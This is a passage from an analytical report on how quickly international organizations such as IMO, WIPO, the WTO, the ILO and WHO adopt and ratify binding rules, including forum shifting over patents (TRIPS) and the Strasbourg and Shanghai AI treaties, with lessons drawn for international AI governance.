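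The dispute also delayed three other amendments in the same package, which hardly anyone opposed. One set stricter limits on air pollution from ships in the Northeast Atlantic. The committee had approved those limits in April 2025 and was due to adopt them that October, but adopted them at its next regular session, which ended on 1 May 2026, according to IMO's *Marine Environment Protection Committee “back on track” towards consensus* (2026). Because of the 16-month minimum, the limits cannot enter into force before about September 2027.

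The framework has still not been adopted. The committee met again from 30 November 2026 and was due to resume the adjourned session on 4 December but did not, according to *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty* (Gao, 2026). Delegates instead agreed on the outline of a new text, which they will negotiate in April 2027. Under that outline, the rules would enter into force in 2029 and ships would have to comply from 2030, two years later than originally planned.

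The new text is also weaker. The old draft had two levels of emissions target from the start, but Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) reports that the new outline has only one, which would split into two at an unspecified date. Companies that missed the target could invest in clean-shipping projects instead of paying into the fund, and might earn a return. Tonga attached a statement to the draft warning that it was "simply delaying the major fights" until the next session.

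The World Resources Institute's *Another Delay at IMO Leaves Shipping Industry Without the Certainty It Needs* (2026) blames the delay on a handful of countries. That describes the opposition's leaders better than its size, since it had 57 votes in 2025. IMO Secretary-General Arsenio Dominguez defended the decision not to force a vote, saying that a divided membership would make it harder to write the guidelines and set up the certification that the rules depend on. WIPO's majority similarly held back from voting for years.

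ICAO did adopt a climate rule. In 2016 its members agreed on a scheme under which airlines offset the growth in their emissions, and the Council adopted the detailed standards less than two years later, according to Airport Technology. The scheme required less of governments, because states could choose whether to take part until 2027 and it collected no money for an international fund. Still, the 2016 agreement came 19 years after the Kyoto Protocol required rich countries to work through ICAO on aviation emissions. In both agencies, the fast procedure began only after the political dispute was settled or appeared to be.

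### Founding the body

All these powers come from treaties that governments had to negotiate and ratify in the ordinary way.

| Body | Founding treaty adopted | In force | Ratification time |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICAO | December 1944 | April 1947 | 2 years 4 months |
| WHO | July 1946 | April 1948 | 1 year 9 months |
| IMO | March 1948 | March 1958 | 10 years |
| IAEA | October 1956 | July 1957 | 9 months |

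ICAO is the best case for the view that standing bodies are quick. The United States invited governments to Chicago in the autumn of 1944, and they wrote the *Convention on International Civil Aviation* in about five weeks. The convention needed 26 ratifications, and a provisional organization worked from 1945 until it had them. ICAO's Council adopted its first annex in April 1948, a year after the convention entered into force and less than three and a half years after the Chicago conference. The Council started with technical drafts from the conference.

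IMO took much longer because its founding treaty needed acceptance by 21 states, seven of them with large merchant fleets, according to i-law's *The Ratification of Maritime Conventions*. Several of those states worried that the new agency would interfere in the business side of shipping. If an AI treaty similarly required the countries with the leading AI companies to join before it took effect, those countries could delay it.

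The nine-month figure for the IAEA excludes the negotiation. President Eisenhower proposed the agency in December 1953, three years and eight months before its statute entered into force.

A founding treaty also does not always grant the power to make binding rules. The IAEA cannot impose new safety rules on its members by tacit acceptance, so they needed separate conventions after Chernobyl. IMO also began without tacit acceptance. Governments wrote it into new shipping treaties from 1972, and the first of these entered into force in 1977, 29 years after they agreed to create IMO.

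## The view that blocked rules move to another forum

A government that cannot get a rule from one organization can take the subject to another where it expects to do better. Scholars call this forum shifting. People who stress it worry less about deadlock, because a binding rule that stalls in a Geneva committee may still be adopted elsewhere.

Braithwaite and Drahos (2020), in *Forum-shifting and Contests of Principles*, a chapter of a book first published in 2000, compare forum shifting to the American habit of shopping for a favourable court. They use the term for moving a subject to another organization, leaving an organization, or pursuing the same aim in several at once. They see it mainly as a strategy for powerful states. Helfer, in *Regime Shifting*, describes developing countries and their allies doing the same in response.

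Governments change forums partly to get different rules, but how they divide work among their agencies also matters. De Bièvre and Thomann (2010), in *Forum Shopping in the Global Intellectual Property Rights Regime*, list the specialization of government agencies as one reason for changing forums. A country's patent office usually supplies its delegates to WIPO, and its trade ministry usually supplies its delegates to the World Trade Organization (WTO), so moving a subject can change who speaks for the country.

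### Patents leave WIPO

The best-known case began with medicines. The Paris Convention let each country decide what it would patent. India's 1970 patent law covered methods of making a drug but not the drug itself, so Indian companies could use another method to make the same medicine and sell it for a fraction of the Western price. Edmund Pratt, head of the American drug company Pfizer, complained that it was losing market share in such countries, although those countries never provided much more than 10 to 12 per cent of its sales. This account comes from *Who Owns the Knowledge Economy?* (Drahos and Braithwaite, 2004), a detailed work by two severe critics of the outcome.

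WIPO opened a conference to revise the Paris Convention in February 1980. The United States hoped for stronger patents. Developing countries, which made up two-thirds of the convention's members by the mid-1980s, wanted more freedom to grant compulsory licences, which let someone use an invention without the patent owner's consent. They also wanted to make some of these licences exclusive, which the United States regarded as little better than expropriation. The United States was almost alone at the sessions of 1981 and 1982, and the conference never adopted a revision.

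Pfizer and other American companies concluded that WIPO would not give them the rules they wanted. From 1981 Pratt chaired a committee of business leaders that advised the US government on trade. Its task force on intellectual property, under John Opel of IBM, recommended a binding code in the next round of talks under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the treaty that governed world trade before the WTO. Until then, the United States would seek deals with individual countries and threaten trade sanctions against those that refused.

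Congress created the threat in 1984 by letting the president withdraw trade benefits from countries that protected American intellectual property poorly. Between 1985 and 1994 the US government opened 11 such cases against seven countries. It imposed tariffs in only one, on Brazilian goods in October 1988. Brazil challenged them under GATT but began drafting a patent law in 1990, and the United States lifted the tariffs that July. A former American negotiator told Drahos and Braithwaite that accepting a worldwide agreement was "no big deal" after bilateral deals like these.

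The American companies also had to win over Europe and Japan, whose governments showed little interest at first. The European Commission wanted an agreement on counterfeit goods and was willing to leave the rest for later. In March 1986, 13 American corporations formed a committee that sent delegations to urge European and Japanese companies to lobby their own governments. When ministers opened the trade round in Punta del Este, Uruguay, that September, the United States and Europe were on the same side. India, Brazil and others argued that the subject belonged at WIPO, but they accepted three vague paragraphs that put it on the agenda.

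In June 1988 business groups from the United States, Europe and Japan published a blueprint of almost a hundred pages that went far beyond most countries' practice at the time. The groups proposed patents on all products, whereas a WIPO study that year found that 49 of the Paris Convention's 98 members did not allow patents on medicines. More than a hundred ministers signed the resulting Agreement on Trade-Related Aspects of Intellectual Property Rights (TRIPS) in Marrakesh on 15 April 1994.

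| Stage | Date | Years since the Paris conference opened |
|---|---|---|
| WIPO's conference on the Paris Convention opens | February 1980 | |
| Ministers put intellectual property on the agenda of the trade round | September 1986 | 6.6 |
| The United States and Switzerland submit proposals | October 1987 | 7.7 |
| The head of GATT circulates a nearly final text | December 1991 | 11.8 |
| Ministers sign TRIPS | April 1994 | 14.2 |
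| TRIPS enters into force | January 1995 | 14.9 |
| Most of its duties begin for developing countries | January 2000 | 19.9 |
| India and others that had excluded medicines must patent them | January 2005 | 24.9 |

The trade negotiators took seven years and seven months from the ministers' decision in 1986 to signature, longer than the median of six years for the WIPO treaties finished since 1990. They spent more than two of those years waiting for governments to settle other parts of the round, above all agriculture.

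The move did speed up ratification. TRIPS entered into force eight and a half months after signature, while WIPO's treaties of 1994 to 2015 took a median of 4.8 years. TRIPS also bound every WTO member, so it started with far wider coverage than any WIPO treaty had.

### Why governments accepted TRIPS

At WIPO, a country with few inventors had almost nothing to gain from stronger patents, and nobody there could offer it anything else. The trade round had 14 negotiating groups on goods and another on services. Developing countries wanted to sell more food and textiles to rich countries, and could accept stronger patents in exchange. Drahos and Braithwaite think these countries gave up too much, because the agreement on agriculture brought them far smaller benefits than TRIPS brought the United States and Europe.

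Governments also had no good way to refuse. The 1988 business blueprint had assumed a voluntary code, with incentives for developing countries to join later. But the round ended in a single package, which a country had to accept whole to join the new WTO. The United States and the European Community then withdrew from the old GATT, so a country that stayed out would have lost its guaranteed access to the two largest markets in the world.

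Trade sanctions then kept members to what they had signed. If a WTO panel finds that a country has broken TRIPS and the country does not change its law, the winning side can ask for permission to retaliate, usually with tariffs. The United States brought a case against India in 1996 over its handling of patent applications for medicines and had won by January 1998. India amended its law the next year. The Paris Convention lets states take one another to the International Court of Justice, but none had done so. The WTO's system is weaker now because its appeal body stopped hearing cases in December 2019, after the United States blocked the appointment of new judges.

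How far governments consented to TRIPS is disputed. Drahos and Braithwaite say that American trade power crushed the opposition. The United States imposed only one set of tariffs in ten years, but they argue that a threat repeated every year worked better than punishment, and the timing in Brazil supports this. Developing countries also lost the argument during drafting. Rich countries wrote most of the far-reaching proposals, while the group of ten led by India and Brazil spent the early years insisting that GATT was the wrong forum for intellectual property.

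The agreement then obliged governments to change their patent offices, courts and customs services. *The rise and rule of a trade-based strategy* (Sell, 2010) calls these changes "profound and costly". Developing countries got extra time to comply, and the WTO has repeatedly extended the period for the poorest, most recently to 2034, forty years after the agreement was signed.

### Changing TRIPS afterwards

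WTO members accepted TRIPS together but have been slow to amend it. The original text let a country order a local company to make a patented medicine without the owner's consent, but mainly for its own market, which did not help countries with no drug factories. In August 2003, during the AIDS crisis, members agreed to waive the restriction, and in December 2005 they turned the waiver into an amendment.

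The amendment needed acceptance by two-thirds of the members and entered into force more than eleven years later, in January 2017, but only for those that had accepted it. Trade β Blog's *Is it time for WTO members to rethink how ratifications work?* (2023, updated September 2026) notes that Côte d'Ivoire follows the amended version and its neighbour Ghana the original. This difference does not affect medicine imports in practice, because the waiver still covers countries that have not accepted the amendment. The whole membership has never ratified any amendment or new agreement since the WTO began.

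Governments ratified TRIPS quickly in 1994 because refusing meant exclusion from the WTO, but a member that ignores an amendment loses nothing. A similar agreement on a fast-changing technology would have to be right the first time or include an update procedure like those of the International Maritime Organization and the Montreal Protocol.

### A treaty that took effect inside another

TRIPS also revived a WIPO treaty that had failed. In May 1989 a WIPO conference in Washington adopted a treaty to protect the layout of integrated circuits (computer chips). The United States and Japan, then the largest chip makers, voted against it because they thought its minimum term of eight years was too short and its rules on compulsory licences were too loose. The treaty needed only five ratifications to enter into force and never got them.

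Article 35 of TRIPS requires WTO members to follow most of the substantive rules in the 1989 treaty on chip designs, but leaves out its clause on compulsory licences. Other articles raised the minimum term of protection to ten years and made companies that had unknowingly bought copied chips pay a royalty once they learned of the copying. The United States and Japan had failed to get these changes at WIPO but secured them in the GATT negotiations. The treaty had almost no ratifications, but its amended rules bound more than a hundred countries within six years of its adoption.

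Work done at a deadlocked organization can therefore still be used elsewhere. Delegates at WIPO had already defined what a protected layout was and what counted as copying it, so the trade negotiators only had to renegotiate a few clauses. Their changes all favoured the countries that had rejected the original treaty.

### Agreements among a few

When the WIPO talks on patent law collapsed in 2006, the countries that had wanted the treaty already had another forum. The United States had invited other industrialized countries to Alexandria, Virginia, in February 2005 to discuss common patent rules. Twenty years later, that group, which became known as Group B+, had produced no treaty, although the governments that had blocked the talks in Geneva did not take part. Its members disagreed on issues such as whether inventors who publish their work should still be able to patent it.

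Patent offices got some of the practical benefit without a treaty. In July 2006 the American and Japanese offices began a pilot scheme called the Patent Prosecution Highway. An applicant whose claims one office has accepted can ask the other to examine the matching application sooner, though the second office still applies its own law. Many other offices joined, and in 2014 a group of them merged their separate arrangements into one. The scheme is a substitute for a binding rule rather than an example of one, because it obliges no state to change its law.

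The United States meanwhile wrote stronger rules into trade agreements with single countries. Its agreement with Jordan, negotiated between June and October 2000, entered into force in December 2001. Drahos and Braithwaite note that the agreement's patent standards exceed those of TRIPS. The agreement required Jordan to apply the main articles of the WIPO Copyright Treaty, which had not yet entered into force. It also made six articles of a voluntary WIPO recommendation on well-known trademarks binding between the two countries.

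Under TRIPS, a WTO member that gives one country's citizens better intellectual property protection must generally give the same to the citizens of every other member, so a deal between two countries can also benefit companies from others. When Jordan strengthened its patents for American companies, European and Japanese ones benefited too. *Back to Bilateralism?*, a law article on the years after TRIPS, describes such deals as a way of taking back what developing countries had won in 1994. It suggests that TRIPS may have been only a "pause" in a long American habit of dealing with countries one at a time.

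Rules moved into a trade agreement may not survive if the country that wanted them leaves. The United States led the talks on the Trans-Pacific Partnership, which it and eleven other countries signed in 2016 with long chapters on patents and copyright. A new American president withdrew in January 2017. The other eleven kept the trade agreement but suspended 22 of its provisions, about half of them on intellectual property. They had accepted those rules in exchange for access to the American market and had no reason to keep them without it.

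### The shift that failed

The Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement (ACTA) was an attempt to write stricter enforcement rules outside both WIPO and the WTO. The United States, the EU, Japan and eight other governments began formal talks in June 2008 and finished about two and a half years later. They met mostly in secret and published no official draft until April 2010. China, India and Brazil, the main targets of complaints about counterfeiting, did not take part. Eight governments, including the United States and Japan, signed in October 2011, and the EU and 22 of its member states followed in January 2012.

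By then leaked drafts had convinced many Europeans that internet providers would have to police their customers. The final text was milder than the leaks, but tens of thousands of people joined protests in February 2012. On 4 July the European Parliament rejected the agreement by 478 votes to 39. The agreement needed six ratifications to take effect, but only Japan ratified it, that autumn.

The governments that negotiated ACTA chose their partners and so avoided the opposition they would have met at WIPO. They still needed approval from their own parliaments, where opponents could attack the agreement for the way it had been made. The public had hardly followed the TRIPS talks either, but a parliament could reject TRIPS only by rejecting the whole trade round. ACTA was a separate agreement, with no other benefits to offset its drawbacks.

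### Moves against the strong

Developing countries responded to TRIPS by taking parts of intellectual property rule-making to organizations closer to their interests. Helfer identifies four fields in which they did so: biodiversity, plant genetic resources, public health and human rights. At the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, governments spent seven years negotiating a treaty on seeds and other crop material. They adopted it in November 2001, and it entered into force in June 2004. The treaty created a shared pool of crop varieties and forbids anyone who takes material from the pool from claiming rights that would restrict access to it in the form received.

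Much of what the other fields produced was weaker. Resolutions by human rights bodies and declarations on public health are not binding, though they helped the campaign that produced the 2003 waiver on medicines. None of these organizations could authorize trade sanctions, so a developing country that found a conflict between its new rules and TRIPS knew that another government could enforce only TRIPS.

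Middle-sized countries had one clear success when they moved the landmine talks out of a consensus forum and wrote the Mine Ban Treaty. Braithwaite and Drahos's view that changing forums is a strategy for the strong is therefore too narrow. But power still affected which countries the new rules bound, because the great powers could stay out of the mine ban, whereas India and Brazil could not realistically stay out of TRIPS.

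Moving a subject to another forum can also be a way to postpone it. In 1999 Colombia proposed adding a rule on disclosing the origin of genetic material to WIPO's Patent Law Treaty, which was almost finished. Delegates left the rule out and adopted the treaty in June 2000. A few months later the General Assembly assigned the subject to the new committee on genetic resources. The countries that wanted the patent treaty avoided a long dispute over it, but WIPO's members did not adopt a disclosure rule until 2024.

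WIPO changed after losing patents to the trade talks. In 1995 it signed a cooperation agreement with the WTO and took on much of the work of helping poorer countries write laws to comply with TRIPS. In December 1996, 32 months after ministers signed TRIPS, its members adopted the two internet treaties. Fear of becoming irrelevant and pressure from Washington probably both contributed to that speed. The United States could not easily have taken the subject to the trade talks, because the text of TRIPS had been nearly fixed since 1991, before most companies had thought about the internet, and the next trade round was years away.

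### Strasbourg and Shanghai

Governments that want rules for AI have many forums to choose from. A 2023 survey by Maas and Villalobos, cited in Natorski's *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), found 47 proposals for international AI institutions. Natorski writes that governments have added AI to the agendas of existing organizations and set up new groups for it, but that only a few states participate actively and continuously in the most important ones. In 2024 a UN advisory body reported that 118 countries, most of them poorer ones, belonged to none of the main AI initiatives outside the UN (Mills, *UN Pushes AI Governance as China Courts Developing Nations*, 2026).

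Two of these forums have produced treaties.

| | Council of Europe convention | World AI Cooperation Organization |
|---|---|---|
| First formal step | September 2019, a committee to study the idea | July 2025, a Chinese proposal |
| Text settled | adopted May 2024 | signed July 2026 |
| Time taken | 4 years 8 months | just under a year |
| Main content | duties to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when using AI | a council and secretariat for training, technology sharing and cooperation |
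| Leading AI countries that have signed | United States | China |

The Council of Europe is a human rights organization of 46 countries, separate from the EU. Non-member countries can join its treaties, and eleven, including the United States, Japan and Canada, took part in the talks. Delegates began work on the text in April 2022, so the drafting took about two years. China and India did not take part, and Russia had just left the organization after invading Ukraine.

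The convention requires its parties to assess the risks that AI systems pose to human rights and to give people a way to complain, but much of it leaves the details to each government. Parties must apply it to public authorities but may deal with private companies by "other appropriate measures", and it does not cover activities that protect national security. The United States had wanted it to cover only the public sector. So even a group of fairly like-minded governments loosened the rules for the companies that build the most powerful systems.

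Nine states and the EU signed the convention on the first day, 5 September 2024, and Canada, Japan, Switzerland and Ukraine followed within nine months. It needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three from Council of Europe members. A year after it opened for signature, it was still not in force. The United States signed under President Biden, but in February 2025 the next administration declined to sign even a non-binding declaration at the AI summit in Paris, so early US ratification seems very unlikely.

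China moved faster. Its government proposed a world AI cooperation organization on 26 July 2025, according to the state broadcaster CGTN (2026). Representatives of 29 countries, including Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan and Kazakhstan, signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Eight more countries soon joined, and by November there were 38 founding members, according to 曹 and 孙 (2026), in *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*, a report by the state news agency Xinhua. China had just become the first to ratify the agreement, so the other members had not yet accepted it as binding.

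*After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, published by SESEC, a project that represents European standards bodies in China, lists by region the 37 members that had joined by the summer. Sixteen are in Asia, 13 in Africa, five in Latin America and the Caribbean, and three in Europe. None is an EU country, and the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and India have not joined. A Chinese government centre estimated that the members cover nearly half the world's land and people. Their populations add up to closer to 40 per cent of the world's, and China accounts for well over a third of that total.

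The founding agreement sets up an organization and includes little on how anyone should build or use AI. Its priorities are to train people in poorer countries, match those who need AI technology with those who can supply it, and support the UN's work. This explains much of the speed, because a government that signs gets a share in Chinese technology and training and gives up almost nothing. The Strasbourg convention imposes duties on its parties but offers them no technology, money or market access in return. TRIPS combined heavy duties with large benefits, which neither AI treaty does.

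The Shanghai organization could still produce binding or informal rules. SESEC asks whether its open membership will lead to real pluralism or to members adopting Chinese standards. A country that trains its officials in Shanghai and buys Chinese systems may follow Chinese practice even if no treaty requires it to.

Governments have already split this way over cybercrime. The Council of Europe adopted a convention on it in 2001, and the United States, Japan and dozens of other non-members joined. Russia refused, partly because the convention allows investigators in one country to reach some data stored in another. In 2019 Russia persuaded the UN General Assembly to start work on a different treaty, which the Assembly adopted in December 2024. Many parties to the older convention have also signed the newer one, so the two sets of rules overlap more than they clash. A similar overlap is possible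 for AI, since Georgia has signed the Strasbourg convention and also joined the Shanghai organization.

Repeating what happened with TRIPS would require a government to control something that other countries badly need and to make access depend on accepting the rules. The United States could try this by selling advanced chips only to countries that join a safety agreement, and most buyers would probably sign. But the backers of TRIPS were asking others to adopt laws that they mostly had already, so the agreement required few changes from them. Safety rules for the most capable AI systems would mainly restrict American and Chinese companies. Threatening to withhold chips can get buyers to join a treaty, but it gives the country making the threat no reason to limit itself.

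## Whether WIPO is slower than other UN agencies

Moving a subject from WIPO to another organization saves time only if that organization is faster, and the four views differ on whether it would be. Under the first and third, slow treaties are normal everywhere. Under the second, the delay comes from the subjects that reach WIPO, and under the fourth, it comes from WIPO itself.

The table below compares only new treaties and leaves out the procedures by which ICAO, IMO and WHO update existing rules. It includes all three treaties WHO has hosted since 1948 and two recent treaties that went through the normal procedure of the International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN agency for working conditions. It also includes one treaty each, with well-documented dates, from IMO, the Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) and UNESCO, the agency for education, science and culture. Time is measured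 from when an agency's members or governing body decided to negotiate.

| Agency and treaty | Decision to negotiate | Adopted | In force | Time to adoption | Ratification time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WHO: tobacco control | May 1999 | May 2003 | February 2005 | 4 years | 1 year 9 months |
| WHO: protocol on the illicit tobacco trade | July 2007 | November 2012 | September 2018 | 5 years 4 months | 5 years 10 months |
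| WHO: Pandemic Agreement, without its annex | December 2021 | May 2025 | not yet | 3 years 5 months | unfinished |
| ILO: violence and harassment at work | November 2015 | June 2019 | June 2021 | 3 years 7 months | 2 years |
| ILO: platform work | 2023 | June 2026 | not yet | about 3 years | unfinished |
| IMO: ship recycling | December 2005 | May 2009 | June 2025 | 3 years 5 months | 16 years 1 month |
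| FAO: plant genetic resources | November 1993 | November 2001 | June 2004 | 8 years | 2 years 7 months |
| UNESCO: diversity of cultural expressions | October 2003 | October 2005 | March 2007 | 2 years | 1 year 5 months |
| Median of the above | | | | 3.5 years | 2.3 years |
| WIPO: median of finished treaties | | | | 6 years | 4.8 years |

Based on these dates, WIPO is slower at both stages, but the overall difference is smaller. The six treaties in force took a median of about eight years to go from the decision to negotiate to binding law, and WIPO's took about ten.

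### Where the clock starts

WIPO is slow partly because it has a low bar for starting work on a treaty. One government can put a draft before a WIPO committee while most of the others still oppose the idea. Elsewhere, members usually argue for years about whether they want a treaty before formally deciding to negotiate. *Experiences from Environmental Treaty Negotiations* (Kummer Peiry, 2021) describes an example at the UN's environment programme. Norway and Switzerland proposed a treaty on mercury in 2003. Countries that opposed it accepted a programme of technical help as a compromise, and negotiations began only in 2010. Governments adopted the treaty in 2013, three years after negotiations began and ten years after the proposal.

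For six of the subjects above, the next table uses an earlier start date, when someone with official standing proposed international rules or an agency took up the problem.

| Subject | Early starting point | Time to adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Tobacco | May 1995: WHO's members ask for a study of a possible convention | 8 years |
| Pandemics | November 2020: the president of the European Council proposes a treaty | 4 years 6 months |
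| Platform work | January 2019: an ILO commission recommends international rules | 7 years 5 months |
| Ship recycling | 1998: IMO's environment committee takes up the problem | about 11 years |
| Plant genetic resources | 1983: FAO's members adopt a non-binding agreement | 18 years |
| Cultural diversity | February 1999: advisers to the Canadian government propose a treaty | 6 years 8 months |

Counted from the first proposal, the other agencies' treaties took a median of 7.7 years. WIPO's finished treaties took 7.5 years from when someone first raised the subject there. The choice of starting points is debatable, and two of the other agencies' proposals came from outside the agency that later adopted the treaty. But most of WIPO's apparent disadvantage in reaching a text disappears when the earlier years are counted for every agency.

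### Fixed dates and votes

The ILO has the most regular procedure of the five. Its conference meets every June. Each country sends two government delegates, one employers' delegate and one workers' delegate, and each of the four has a vote. Once the Governing Body, the ILO's board, puts a subject on the agenda, ILO's *Rules of the game* (2019) sets out what follows:

1. The secretariat compares national laws and sends governments, employers and workers a questionnaire.
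2. One year's conference discusses the conclusions that the secretariat draws from the replies.
3. The secretariat writes a draft convention, collects comments and revises it.
4. The next year's conference amends the draft and votes on it. Adoption takes a two-thirds majority.

The ILO's process usually takes three to four years. It avoids two of the delays in the Marrakesh talks because delegates always work from one text and already know the date of the conference that will vote on it.

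No single government can block an ILO convention, which needs two-thirds of the votes. Governments hold half the votes, so if everyone takes part, even all the governments together need support from a third of the other delegates. If every employer voted no, a convention would still pass with the votes of all the workers and five-sixths of the governments. Employers therefore have a reason to bargain over the wording instead of refusing. The last rounds often run through the night, according to *How are international labour standards born*, an article in UN Today that quotes an ILO adviser on settling for a result "everyone can live with".

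The newest ILO convention covers people who find work through digital platforms, such as drivers, couriers and workers who label data. Delegates adopted it on 12 June 2026 by 406 votes to 8, with 36 abstentions, according to Human Rights Watch's *ILO Adopts Landmark Treaty on Gig Work* (2026). Employers hold a quarter of the votes, and far fewer delegates than that opposed it or abstained, so many employers probably supported it.

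Convention n°193 matters for AI because platforms use software to assign jobs, set pay and suspend accounts. ILO's *How will the new convention n°193 promote decent work* explains that the convention never mentions artificial intelligence but applies to automated systems that monitor workers or make decisions about them. Governments must ensure transparency and give workers a way to have such decisions reviewed. A UN agency has thus written binding rules on one use of AI about three years after deciding to, or seven counting from the 2019 commission.

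Part of the explanation is that the convention leaves much to national law. For example, it does not say which platform workers are employees, but requires each government to make sure that companies classify them correctly. The ILO had failed on a similar question in 1998, when its conference could not finish a convention on contract labour because employers and workers disagreed about whom it should protect. The conference adopted a non-binding recommendation in 2006.

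ILO votes can also fail because too few delegates vote. In 2005, the vote on a convention on work in fishing fell just short of the quorum after most employers abstained. Delegates adopted the convention two years later, a short delay by WIPO's standards. The ILO tends to drop a subject that fails or bring it back as a recommendation, whereas WIPO keeps it on the agenda.

UNESCO adopted its cultural convention by vote despite opposition from the United States. The convention confirms that governments may support their own films, music and books, but the United States saw it as cover for trade barriers. The General Conference, which meets every two years, asked for a draft in October 2003 and adopted the convention in October 2005 by 148 votes to 2, with only Israel joining the United States. At WIPO, American opposition helped block diplomatic conferences on two drafts until 2022.

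The convention is meant to support other treaties without being subordinate to them, but under another clause, a concession to the losing side, it does not change any party's duties under those treaties. Governments therefore avoided saying whether the convention or world trade law prevails in a conflict. The United States has never joined the convention.

### Easy to adopt, easy to leave unratified

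An ILO convention normally enters into force twelve months after two ratifications, so most take effect quickly. Governments must put each new convention before their parliaments, normally within a year, but parliaments are free to do nothing. States that ratify cannot make reservations, so they can opt out of an article only if the convention allows it.

As a result, many conventions have few members. Pasqualeto and Scodro (2022), in *(Re)thinking the International Labour Law*, counted ratifications of the 79 conventions and protocols that the ILO considered up to date in November 2021.

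| Group | Average number of ratifications, out of 187 members |
|---|---|
| All 79 | 56.8 |
| The ten most ratified | 169.2 |
| The ten least ratified | 7.9 |
| All except the ten most ratified | about 41 |

The last row follows from the others. The ten most ratified ILO conventions are those on basic rights, such as the bans on forced labour and child labour, and two on administration. In 2020, 21 years after its adoption, the convention on the worst forms of child labour became the first to be ratified by every member. The pattern continued at the June 2026 conference, where nine countries deposited 13 ratifications, including seven for basic-rights conventions, according to ILO's *International Labour Conference ends with adoption of the first Convention* (2026).

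The platform convention is one of the more specialized ones. The most similar older convention is probably the 1996 one on people who do paid work at home, which had 11 ratifications after 25 years. The convention on violence and harassment reached 50 within about six years, according to *From standard setting to the shop floor*, published by the International Transport Workers' Federation (ITF). WIPO compares well, with a median of 57 parties for its seven treaties adopted between 1996 and 2015, although it took longer to write them.

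ILO members noticed the problem and shifted toward non-binding recommendations. In about the two decades after 1998, they adopted nine binding texts and 17 recommendations, according to Jakovleski, Jerbi and Biersteker in *The ILO's Role in Global Governance*. Nine of those recommendations stood alone instead of filling in the details of a convention. Delegates have since adopted four more conventions, including the one on platforms, so the shift was not permanent.

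### Questions left to an annex

WHO's members first used their treaty-making power to regulate tobacco. The World Health Assembly set up a negotiating body in May 1999, which held six sessions between October 2000 and early 2003. The Assembly adopted the convention by consensus in May 2003. Parties must put health warnings on at least 30 per cent of the main surfaces of a cigarette pack and ban tobacco advertising as far as their constitutions allow. The convention took only four years to adopt even though it imposes substantive duties. Governments could carry out most of these duties through their own laws, regardless of what other countries did.

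Cigarette smuggling was different, because a country can hardly trace a pack across three borders without help from the others. The convention covered smuggling in general terms. In 2007 the parties decided to negotiate a protocol, which requires its members to build a tracking system and mark every pack. Both treaties needed 40 ratifications, which took eighteen months for the convention and more than five years for the protocol.

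Governments also postponed the hardest part of the Pandemic Agreement. Some countries wanted fast access to samples and genetic sequences of dangerous germs so that their companies could develop vaccines. Others, mostly poorer, had given samples before and then been among the last to receive the products. The agreement outlines a bargain between them in which participating manufacturers give WHO rapid access to a fifth of their production during a pandemic emergency, at least half of it free. An annex on sharing pathogens and benefits, known as PABS, will set out how the system works.

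Talks on the WHO Pandemic Agreement opened after a special session of the World Health Assembly in December 2021, and governments gave themselves until May 2024 to finish. They reached agreement a year late, in 2025, and only by leaving an annex for later. They then missed the May 2026 deadline for the annex. The next month, WHO published an *Open letter to leaders of G7, G20, BRICS and all nations* (2026), urging them to finish it.

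By the September session, negotiators were still working on which germs the annex should cover, which laboratories and databases should take part, and what a country must do when it detects a new pathogen. Several delegations saw no reason to rush, given the stakes (Ramakrishnan, 2026, *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*). But one of the agreement's architects publicly warned about the delay (Health Policy Watch, 2026, *Pandemic Agreement Negotiator Warns Against Losing Momentum*). In November, Anne-Claire Amprou, the French ambassador for global health, joined the leadership of the talks (Cullinan, 2026, *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*). Governments now aim to put the annex before the Assembly in May 2027 (WHO, 2026, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*).

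The dispute is also wider than the annex. In September 2026 the United States and the EU both declined to support a non-binding UN declaration on pandemics. The Jerusalem Post (2026) reported that the EU did so because technology transfer "must be voluntary".

The figure of 3 years 5 months in the first table therefore understates how long the Pandemic Agreement is taking. States cannot sign it until the Assembly adopts the annex, so at best the full text will have taken almost five and a half years. It then needs 60 ratifications. If they come as fast as they did for the tobacco convention, the agreement will become binding in about 2029, more than seven years after talks began. Few subjects could have been more urgent, since COVID-19 killed millions of people and shut down much of the world economy. That urgency led governments to start negotiating within two years, but it did not resolve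 their disagreements over payment and sharing.

FAO's plant treaty followed a similar course. It required some companies that profit from its shared pool of crop varieties to pay into a fund, but it did not set the rate. The treaty's governing body did so in June 2006, four years and seven months after adoption. Little money came in. The parties began talks on better terms in 2013, but the talks collapsed in 2019.

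At agencies whose assemblies meet every year or two, delegates are tempted to postpone the parts they can't agree on and adopt the rest on time. WIPO has no fixed date for adopting treaties, so its members more often keep the whole draft and fail to reach a diplomatic conference. Other agencies are faster partly because they adopt texts that leave the same kind of disagreement unresolved.

### What has to happen before a treaty takes effect

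IMO's ship-recycling convention is the slowest in the table to take effect, although IMO is the agency best known for quick technical rules. Workers break up most of the world's old ships on beaches in South Asia, where asbestos, oil and falling steel injure and kill many of them. IMO published voluntary guidelines in 2003, decided in 2005 to turn the subject into a treaty, and adopted it in Hong Kong in 2009. Those four years were quick, partly because delegates could build on the guidelines.

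The convention then took 16 years to enter into force. It needed 15 states, which together had to account for 40 per cent of the world's merchant tonnage and have enough recycling yards to handle a set share of their own fleets. Many countries could have counted towards the 15, but the recycling requirement depended on a few, above all India and Bangladesh. India joined in 2019. Bangladesh and Liberia, which has one of the largest ship registers, joined on the same day in June 2023, and the convention took effect two years later.

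Conditions for entry into force have delayed other shipping treaties too, whichever agency set them. IMO's convention on ballast water, which can carry harmful species between oceans, needed 30 states with 35 per cent of world tonnage and took more than 13 years to enter into force. The ILO's Maritime Labour Convention of 2006 needed 30 members with a third of world tonnage and took seven and a half years, whereas ILO conventions usually need two ratifications. The fishing convention needed ten ratifications, eight of them from coastal states, and took ten years.

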